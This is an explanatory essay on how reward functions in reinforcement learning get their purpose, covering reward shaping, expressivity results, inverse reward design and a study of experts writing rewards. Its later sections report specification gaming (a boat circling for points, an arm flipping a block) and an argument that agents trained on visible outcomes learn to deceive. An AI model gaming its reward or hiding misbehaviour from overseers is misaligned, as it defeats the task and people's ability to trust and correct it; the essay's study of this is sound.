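# How Reward Functions in AI Agents Get Their Purpose, by Design or by Optimisation

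## Reward functions, and two ways a thing can come to be for something

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that high numbers become more common. The rule can be very short. The one for AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other moment (Mathewson, *The Reward Problem*, 2024).

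The word "function" has two meanings here. In mathematics, a function is a mapping that fixes one output for every input. A reward function is a function in this sense, and as a mapping it cannot be wrong. In biology, and in ordinary talk about tools, a thing's function is what it is for. A heart is for pumping blood, and it can fail to do that. "Purpose" is the clearer word for this second meaning, and using it leaves "function" for the mapping. A rule for scoring a robot is a mapping that may also have a purpose, and what that purpose is depends on where purposes come from.

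### A robot, a rug and a return

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward function gives +1 for each unit of dust that a sensor in its intake registers. The robot's builders want clean floors. Most of the dust in the training rooms lies on one rug.

At each time step the robot is in some state, a description of its situation, such as where it is, how much charge it has and what its camera shows. It takes an action, such as turning or driving forward. The robot then enters a new state, and the learning algorithm receives a number called the reward signal. This number can differ from the one specified by the rule behind it. For example, a loose wire could turn every signal to zero while the rule stayed as the engineers wrote it.

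In supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, each training example comes with its correct answer, but the robot isn't given correct answers. The philosopher Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out another difference. A classifier's answer has no effect on the next image it receives, whereas a reinforcement learner's action helps determine its next state. An action that brings no reward now may therefore be the only way to reach a state where a lot of reward is available.

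A policy is the agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that follow from a given moment, usually with less weight on the later ones. The result is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1.

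Suppose the robot is in a hallway with three steps left in its run. If it stays there, it collects 2, 2 and 1 units of dust. It could instead cross bare floorboards to the rug and collect nothing, then clean the rug's edge for 1 unit and its middle for 6. With a discount rate of 0.9 the two returns are:

- hallway: 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.61
- rug: 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.76

The rug has the higher total, although its first step gives no reward. With a discount rate of 0.5, the hallway totals 3.25 and the rug 2.00, so the hallway comes out ahead even though the rule for scoring dust is the same. When theorists speak of the behaviour that a reward function makes best, they therefore mean best given a discount rate, an environment and a length of run. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) notes that poorly chosen rewards and penalties can also cancel out when they are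 added up. If the designers took off a point for each knock against the furniture, a robot that picked up one unit of dust per knock would score the same as one that stood still.

A value function is an estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a state or an action. In exact form, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the average return from that state onward:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

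Value is a forecast of the reward a robot will receive from a given point on, while reward is what it receives at a single step. For a robot that always takes the rug route, the hallway has a value of 5.76 at the start of the run, even though the first step from it earns no reward.

### One number, two jobs

According to Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the reward function in standard theory both defines success and describes the feedback the agent receives while it learns. It defines success because the best behaviour is, by definition, the behaviour that maximises reward.

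The feedback does its work through small corrections. A common family of methods, temporal-difference learning, keeps a running estimate $V$ of the value of each state and revises it after every step by some fraction of the error

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the state the robot has just left and $s'$ the one it has reached. Start every estimate at zero, send the robot along the rug route three times, and apply each correction in full. On the first run the estimate for the rug's middle rises to 6 and the estimate for its edge to 1, while the hallway stays at zero. On the second run the edge rises to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the hallway to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third the hallway reaches 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76, the return worked out above. Credit for the dust in the middle of the rug has travelled back, one state per run, to the decision to leave the hallway. At no point did the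 algorithm consult a definition of success. It used the numbers that arrived.

A reward function can define success well but train an agent poorly, or the reverse, and Mathewson's examples from computer games include a case of each. OpenAI's researchers trained a team of agents for the battle game Dota on a weighted mix of game signals chosen by people who knew the game well. In a side experiment, they rewarded an agent only for winning and penalised it for losing. That reward matched success exactly, but training took about ten times as long and partly stalled midway. Sony AI's racing agent for Gran Turismo was rewarded for progress around the track, which gave quick feedback. But an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect progress without risking a crash, instead of learning to win, so the team had to add a reward for overtaking.

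*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this as a general trade-off. Rewards given at every step are easier to learn from than rewards given only at the goal, but harder to specify correctly. The paper recommends first defining the task accurately, and only then adding help for the learner, in a form that doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Some recent work writes the separation into the mathematics. In *RDA* (2026), designing a reward means solving

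$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S(L(E, R), I)$$

The learning algorithm $L$ takes an environment $E$ and a candidate reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A separate score $S$ measures how well that policy's behaviour fits an instruction $I$. For the robot, $I$ might be "keep the floors clean", $S$ an inspector's rating of the floors after a week, and the dust count one candidate for $R$. $S$ alone defines success, and $R$ is a means of producing a policy that scores well on $S$. So the best $R$ need not resemble $S$, and it may change when the engineers switch to another learning algorithm.

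Another, more ordinary cause of the gap between the two jobs is that the designers and the robot observe different things. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) examines the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. In one case it considers, a designer has a goal in mind for a separate learning agent, and the reward function that captures the designer's preferences is a function of the designer's own stream of observations. The robot's builders look at floors, but its reward depends on what passes a sensor in the intake. The reward will therefore rank policies as the builders would only to the extent that the sensor count rises and falls with what they see.

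How far reward really does the defining job is disputed. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that in many set-ups it is a mistake to read reward as a measure of how good an outcome is. He says reward changes a network so that the computations that led to it become more likely to run again, and nothing in that process guarantees that the network will end up pursuing reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting away rubbish. He thinks this strengthens whatever computations were running in the network at the time, and those probably concerned rubbish and bins, not the button. He limits the argument to the family of learning algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Even with those algorithms, designers can still use the dust count to decide which of two robots did better, whatever the count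 did to either robot's network.

Animals raise the same difficulty. In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in a human being could correspond to a reward function. He concludes that it must be simple enough to serve as an innate teaching signal and must also be something a person could sensibly be trying to achieve. Standard theory assumes that one quantity meets both demands. He denies this for natural agents and treats the signal as evidence about value. He gave the talk in May 2026 at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, whose organisers counted the meaning of "reward" among the field's underexamined foundations.

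### What a thermostat and a heart are for

If the reward function has jobs to do, something must make them its jobs. A thermostat and a heart illustrate the two obvious candidates.

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold. It is for keeping the room warm because somebody built it, or put it on the wall, to do that. This is a design function, a purpose that a thing has because its maker or user intended it to have that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a computer's trackpad, which is for moving the cursor because its designer or user intends it to do that.

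On the usual biological account, the heart's purpose comes from natural selection, not from anyone's intention. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well survived to leave offspring with similar hearts. Pumping therefore explains why hearts exist, unlike the thumping noise they also make, which didn't help the animals survive or reproduce. This kind of purpose is called a selected function, meaning the purpose a thing has because earlier versions were kept for having that effect. The philosopher Karen Neander's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is stricter. It requires that what the organ did contributed to the ancestors' fitness and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Some philosophers add that the selection must be recent, because the ancestors of penguins had forelimbs for flying, but a penguin's flippers are no longer for that. Other theories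 define purpose without referring to history.

A design function depends on someone's intention and a selected function depends on the thing's past, so neither is fixed by what the thing is doing now. That is why a thing with a purpose can malfunction. A thermostat with a corroded contact is still for keeping the room warm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which can have the purpose of secreting the hormone melatonin even though it is unable to secrete any. If a thing's purpose were whatever it is now disposed to do, the broken thermostat would count as working when it left the room cold. Calling a part defective describes it, but does not imply that anyone ought to want it repaired. Similarly, a reward function could serve its purpose perfectly even if that purpose was bad.

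A robot in training may get purposes from both sources, because it has makers and a history of changes that lasted or did not. Butlin argues that learning from feedback can give rise to purposes much as natural selection does. Training a neural network preserves the combinations of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that have the right effects and alters those that have the wrong ones. According to Butlin, such a process needs a system with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from it, outputs that affect it, and feedback on which the survival of the features depends. The robot has all of these. When a feature stabilises because of some effect, its purpose is to produce that effect.

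Butlin grants that the analogy is imperfect. Natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce, whereas the robot is a single system whose parts persist or change without leaving offspring. Whether persistence is enough depends on how loosely one uses the word "selection". Butlin's case is helped by the fact that methods of learning are themselves products of evolution or design, and so already have purposes. This makes it less strange to hold their products to a standard than it would be for a boulder that stays put because it is heavy.

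### The rule, the dispositions and the states inside

Three things in the robot example might have a purpose: the scoring rule, the dispositions that training produces in the policy, and any state inside the robot that represents reward or value. Claims about what "the reward" is for often shift from one of these to another.

The scoring rule has a design function because people chose one point per registered unit of dust in the expectation that a robot trained on it would clean floors. Like reward itself, the rule has two jobs, which here are to mark out good cleaning and to teach it, and it could fail at either. Suppose a robot found that it could shake dust out of its bin and collect it again. Its return would climb while the floor got no cleaner, so the rule would have failed to mark out good cleaning. The mapping would still contain no error, since the sensor would register dust and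 the rule would count it, as it does for every robot.

A disposition is a tendency to do a certain thing in a certain kind of state. After training, the robot tends to head for the rug, though nobody wrote that tendency. It survived because it led to reward in the training rooms, so on Butlin's account it has a selected function. It is harder to settle what that function is. During training, heading for the rug brought the robot to the rug, and together with that it took dust off the floor and raised the sensor count. In a house where the rug is clean and the dust is in the kitchen, heading for the rug still brings the robot there but removes no dust. If the tendency persisted because it got the robot to the rug, the robot is doing what the tendency is for, but if it persisted because it removed dust, the robot is malfunctioning.

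Some agents also have internal states that represent reward or value. Butlin describes the algorithm R-Max, which keeps one table of the reward it expects in each state and another of where each action is likely to lead. It chooses actions by calculating several steps ahead. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, estimated how much future score each action would bring, without storing a table of rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology*, actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value function together. Other methods adjust only the policy, and an agent trained that way may have no state that represents reward or value, or none that anyone has identified.

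Such a state differs from the reward function, though the two are easy to confuse. The entry for the rug in an R-Max table is an estimate that the system builds from the signals it has received, and it can be out of date. If the owner beats the rug on Saturday, the table will still predict 6 units on Sunday, but the scoring rule, which has not changed, would award nothing for a clean rug. Only the estimate can be false in this way, because it is about something, while the rule just assigns numbers.

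The scoring rule is usually part of the training process, not the finished agent. Engineers commonly fix it before training starts, and their software applies it to what the robot does. They often stop training and freeze the policy once performance is good enough. The customer's robot may still have a dust sensor, perhaps to light a lamp when the bin is full, but the sensor's counts no longer change the policy. The makers could keep using the rule to grade robots in people's homes, in which case it would still define success but would not change the policy. In Butlin's view, a frozen system like this can still have goals, because its actions still come from the learning that shaped it.

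Some agents, however, keep learning after release, and for them the reward rule stays in force. Animals generate their own reward signals. Butlin points out that an organism has to work out how rewarding a thing is from what it perceives. Mathewson describes proposals to build artificial agents that similarly compute their own reward, using a function that an outer evolutionary process has shaped and that the agent cannot alter within its lifetime. For an ordinary frozen robot, though, the rule is in the company's training code, so correcting the rule alone would not stop the machine from circling a clean rug. The makers would have to retrain it or change its policy in some other way.

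## Reward functions written by a designer

A designer who writes a reward function by hand may want it to state the task, teach it, or both. In the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward signal to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this advice and points out that Sutton and Barto depart from it in the same book by adding a bonus to one agent's reward to make it explore.

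Designers face this temptation because they have to trade off specifying a task exactly against helping the agent learn it quickly. Giving the cleaning robot one point for a floor that passes inspection would specify the task exactly, but the robot learns faster when its reward is based on the dust count.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines how reward functions state a task, leaving aside how they help an agent learn it. In the paper's setup, an onlooker, Alice, chooses a task for a learner, Bob, perhaps using knowledge of the environment that Bob could never acquire. She can express the task to him through a reward function. With this setup, it is possible to determine mathematically whether reward functions can express every task she might choose.

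### What a sum of rewards can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards, which would mean that a reward function can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold, without proving or refuting it.

They represent a goal as a set of preferences. The things compared are histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries that yield different histories with different probabilities. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed:

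- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these guarantee that each history can be assigned a utility $u$ such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An engineer could then set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But this reward depends on everything that has happened since the start, and the agent and the engineer may both lack the memory to compute it. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the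 most recent step.

For a Markov reward to suffice, the goal must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends on the step and not on the histories. The main theorem of the paper is that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for which

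$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ put in front. The discount here belongs to the goal. An engineer who changes it to speed up learning may be changing what the reward asks for.

A reasonable wish can fail the fifth condition. Suppose the robot brushes the left half of a velvet rug and then the right half, and the owner doesn't mind whether it brushes north or south as long as both halves match. Let the reward for the right half be $b_N$ for brushing north and $b_S$ for brushing south. If the robot brushed the left half north, brushing the right half north must earn more than brushing it south, so $b_N > b_S$. If it brushed the left half south, the same reasoning gives $b_S > b_N$, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Abel and colleagues give a case with the same structure, and another in which an agent on a grid may go in any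 direction but must not change it.

The problem is partly how the designers describe the situation. If the robot's state includes the direction in which it brushed the left half, a reward function can reward it for matching that direction. Bowling and colleagues report that this kind of change to the state works for such cases in general. Abel and colleagues also describe a different failure, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. A reward function cannot distinguish between two policies that produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from their definition of a goal.

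Inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists and report failure otherwise. These algorithms need a complete description of the environment, which the designer of a household robot does not have.

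Adding detail to the state does not help when a goal breaks one of the first four conditions. Suppose the owner wants as much dust removed as possible, provided that the neighbours complain about noise no more than once a week on average. A quiet setting removes 4 units of dust and brings one complaint a week. A loud setting removes 10 units and brings two complaints, so the owner prefers the quiet one. Now suppose a coin flip determines each week whether the robot runs. The quiet setting then averages 2 units and half a complaint, while the loud one averages 5 units and one complaint. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the loud setting. This reversal violates independence, so no single-number reward captures the goal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with such a constraint can violate both independence and continuity.

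*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against the view, defended by Silver and colleagues, that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives well enough for general intelligence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reward hypothesis a dogma of the field, because a reward function can only encode goals whose parts can all be compared and measured on one scale. For example, a reward function has to put a number on both justice and mercy, even for someone who cannot rank them, which is different from being indifferent between them. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. But in environments without chance, it can only sort fixed policies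 into two classes, so it cannot rank three policies as good, better and best.

### Bonuses that leave the task alone

An agent may learn slowly even from a reward that specifies the task exactly, so engineers add shaping rewards, which are bonuses for progress along the way. A badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the robot moves only between the hallway and the rug, the discount rate is 1, and the builders give it +1 whenever it moves from the hallway to the rug and nothing when it moves back. It can then earn 100 points by going back and forth a hundred times without collecting any dust.

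Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 0 in the hallway and 1 on the rug, and $\gamma = 1$, the robot gains 1 going to the rug and loses 1 coming back, so the lap sums to zero.

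The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a run of $T$ steps from $s_0$, the bonuses add to the discounted return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the run never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the robot's choices don't affect its starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the policies that were best before are still best.

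The three-step run from the previous section gives a check with numbers. The discount rate was 0.9, and the rug route paid 0, 1 and 6, for a return of 5.76. Set the potential to 5 at both the edge and the middle of the rug and to 0 in the hallway and at the end of the run. The rewards on the rug route become:

- crossing to the rug: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- cleaning the edge: 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5
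- cleaning the middle: 6 + 0 − 5 = 1

The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.76. But the first step now gives a reward of 4.5, compared with 2 for staying in the hallway, so the robot gets a useful signal on its first run, before credit propagates back from the rug.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* includes a proof that any bonus other than a difference of potentials can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. With a discount rate of 1, a bonus that sums to zero around every loop can always be written as a difference of potentials, so any other bonus rewards or penalises the agent for going round some loop.

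The best-known case is a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe how the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly and gave it a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy became to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Rewarding an agent at every step for being somewhere good creates a similar incentive to linger. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this direct shaping, which rewards the level of the potential $\Phi$, with potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in $\Phi$.

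Under the theorem, shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, whether or not anyone wanted that ranking. If the dust count favours shaking out the bin, the shaped dust count will too. The guarantee also concerns the best policies, and an agent may not have reached a best policy if its training stops early.

### A written reward as evidence

A reward function that expresses a task correctly in one environment may not do so in another. Abel and colleagues prove the stronger claim that a task can be expressible in each of several environments taken separately, even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They conclude that the designer has to know which environment the agent will inhabit.

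A designer usually doesn't know every situation her robot will face. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of an engineer who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. They propose that the robot should infer her real objective from the written reward, taking into account that she wrote it with certain situations in mind.

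To make the inference precise, describe each run by a list of features $\phi$, such as units of dust collected and metres travelled on each type of floor. A reward is a weighted sum of these features. Write $\tilde{w}$ for the weights the designer wrote down, $w^*$ for the weights that would express what she wants, and $\tilde{M}$ for the training rooms. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the runs that a robot makes in those rooms when it follows $\tilde{w}$. The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in training, as judged by her true objective:

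$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi})$$

A high $\beta$ means that she is good at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by $\tilde{Z}(w)$ stops the inference from favouring weights that give high reward to every possible behaviour.

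Suppose the cleaning robot's builders trained it on carpet and tile, and a customer has a cork floor that its wheels might gouge. The written reward gives +1 per unit of dust and, because nobody thought of cork, 0 per crossing of a cork floor. For the dust term, let $\beta$ be 1 and suppose the builders could have written either +1 per unit, which makes the robot collect 5 units, or −1, which makes it collect none. If they really value dust collection at +1, the probability that they write +1 is $e^5/(e^5+1)$, about 0.993. If they value it at −1, the probability that they write +1 is $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+1)$, about 0.007. If both values were equally likely beforehand, the written reward raises the probability that dust is worth collecting from 50% to 99.3%.

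Cork is different because there is none in the training rooms, so the cork entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whichever reward the builders write. Neither the numerator nor $\tilde{Z}$ therefore depends on the cork weight. If the prior treats cork and dust separately, the posterior for cork is the same as the prior, and the zero in the written reward is no evidence that cork is safe to drive on.

Whether the robot should cross the cork depends on how it plans. Suppose the prior gives a 10% chance that each crossing does 5 points' worth of damage, and otherwise none. A route over the cork collects 6 units of dust and a detour collects 4. On average the cork route is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that averaging discards the uncertainty, since it is equivalent to planning with a single set of mean weights. Their robot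 samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. The cork route is then worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 4.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland by counting how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had 5% lava. In some tests the robot had no feature that marked lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Robots that followed the written reward exactly entered lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava in the test, which is a simple model of reward hacking. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had already sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. Robots that followed the written reward did worse because the classifier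 labelled some lava as target. Robots that used inverse reward design did worse because they had to reason about behaviour in terrain the classifier had sorted, which made it harder to find weights that matched the behaviour.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their model assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that designers' mistakes are random. If designers tend to make the same mistakes, the posterior will be wrong in a predictable direction. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each environment, and combines these rewards as observations of one objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the set of possible true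 objectives can differ from the set of rewards a designer can write. Even if none of those rewards exactly matches what she wants, the one she writes is still informative.

Inverse reward design changes what counts as success for a written reward. The reward has to be good evidence of what its author wanted in the places she had in mind, but it no longer has to define good behaviour everywhere. The builders' reward met that standard, so a robot that gouges the cork has misused it.

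### A high score and an undone task

Most agents optimise their reward functions as written. Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, the arm flipped the red one over so that its bottom face was on top.

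Whether the reward failed depends on what it was for. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people who develop learning algorithms can regard the flip as a good sign. These developers want to know whether an algorithm finds ways to score highly, and this one did. For someone who wants stacked blocks, the same reward failed to specify the task. The reward function was identical in both cases and returned the right number for every height, but the people using it had different purposes for it.

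The designer's role also varies. In the Lego example, the omission is obvious in hindsight, since a fuller rule would also have required the red block to be upright and aligned with the blue one. In another example, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to false assumptions about the simulator's physics, which the designer may never have considered. They therefore count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task specification.

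A reward can serve its purpose for years and then stop serving it just because the learning algorithm has improved, even though nobody has edited the rule or changed their mind about the task. A weak algorithm may never discover the flip and may learn something close to stacking, while a stronger one finds the loophole in the same reward. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that specifying tasks correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

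Surprising behaviour can be gaming or good work, depending on whether the outcome was the one people wanted. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol astonished Go experts and helped the program win. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and Move 37 at two ends of a spectrum and say they have no objective way of dividing it. The score cannot divide it, because both behaviours scored well.

A more recent essay, *Reward Function Design*, separates specification gaming, in which the reward function rewards unwanted behaviour, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's learned estimates of value differ from the reward in new situations. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is people who refuse an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though taking it would be rewarding. Correcting the reward function would fix specification gaming but might not help with goal misgeneralisation.

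The essay also criticises almost all the rewards in the literature because they depend only on what an agent visibly does or brings about. Under such rewards, penalising an agent for lying amounts to penalising it for getting caught. The author predicts that advanced agents trained this way will learn to deceive, and proposes rewards that depend partly on an agent's internal states, as he thinks human social drives do. He supports this prediction about systems that don't yet exist with argument, not experiment. The premise about visibility is easier to accept. If the robot's builders deduct points whenever a camera shows it pushing dust under the rug, it loses no points for doing so out of the camera's view.

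### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues used computer experiments and a study of 30 experts to examine what happens when skilled people write a reward by trial and error. They worried about overfitting, in which a reward works well with the algorithm its designer used but badly with others.

They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent has 200 steps to move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the previous one, and after a drink it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They chose each number from nine values and removed the functions that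 obviously rewarded endless drinking, which left 5,196.

For each of the 5,196 rewards, the researchers trained ten agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and recorded the true score over 2,000 runs. Then they changed the discount rate or the learning rate (the size of each correction) and trained again. If a reward's quality did not depend on these settings, the ranking of the rewards should have stayed roughly the same. They also ranked 107 rewards written by participants in the expert study under four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

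| What changed between the rankings | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount rate, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount rate, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
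| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

The same reward function could succeed with one discount rate or learning algorithm and fail with another. One gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, its average score was between 86,653 and 101,922 with a discount rate of 0.8, and between 4,965 and 20,234 with a rate of 0.99. Another averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and the gap remained statistically significant when the researchers repeated the comparison 30 times. The best reward function also differed in every comparison except the one between PPO and A2C, where it was the true score for both.

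A discount rate helps determine which policy is best, so a reward that fails under a new discount rate may now define a different task. The learning-rate result doesn't have this problem, since a learning rate affects only how the agent learns. The comparisons of algorithms largely avoid it too, because all 107 rewards made the right policy best in at least the easy layouts. But with only 107 rewards, most of the correlations in those comparisons are too uncertain to distinguish no agreement from a little.

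In the expert study, each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The 30 participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American universities. Each received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10. The first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

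The researchers checked whether the best policy under each submitted reward also earned the highest possible true score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, 14 did. So 16 experts, or 53%, submitted a reward that misstated the task in at least one layout of a tiny grid, though they knew the layout could vary. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since the rewards were informative about the experts' aims without defining them correctly.

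Interviews during the task suggested a cause. 83% of participants chose rewards by judging how good each condition was in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger. The resulting reward function gave 0.3 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Although 0.3 is less than 1, the agent maximises the sum of its rewards and can collect 0.3 at almost every step. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate in this way. One of them warned against giving any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

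Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. To test for overfitting, the researchers used standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C to retrain agents on every reward from the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that beat the one they submitted by at least 20,000 points with at least one of the three algorithms. One person discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

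The 68% figure needs careful interpretation, because an earlier reward had to win with only one of three algorithms to count, and the test ignored the settings the participant had chosen. The bonus also went to the best agent, not to the reward that would work most widely, so participants had good reason to tailor the reward to their own algorithm. The study covers one toy problem, and most of its experts were students. Still, the incentive is realistic, since an engineer with a robot to deliver is also paid for an agent that works.

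Booth and colleagues' separate survey of 24 practitioners suggests that the habit extends beyond the laboratory task. Asked about their most recent reward function, 22 said they had refined it by trial and error. Fifteen had started, at least in part, from a reward someone else had written, and ten had started from a performance objective for the task. Eighteen checked their rewards by watching the trained agent's behaviour, and 15 by plotting a performance measure. Seven had changed the reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 because its performance had levelled off too low. The second kind of change is meant to help the agent learn, but it may also alter the goal that the reward specifies without the designer noticing.

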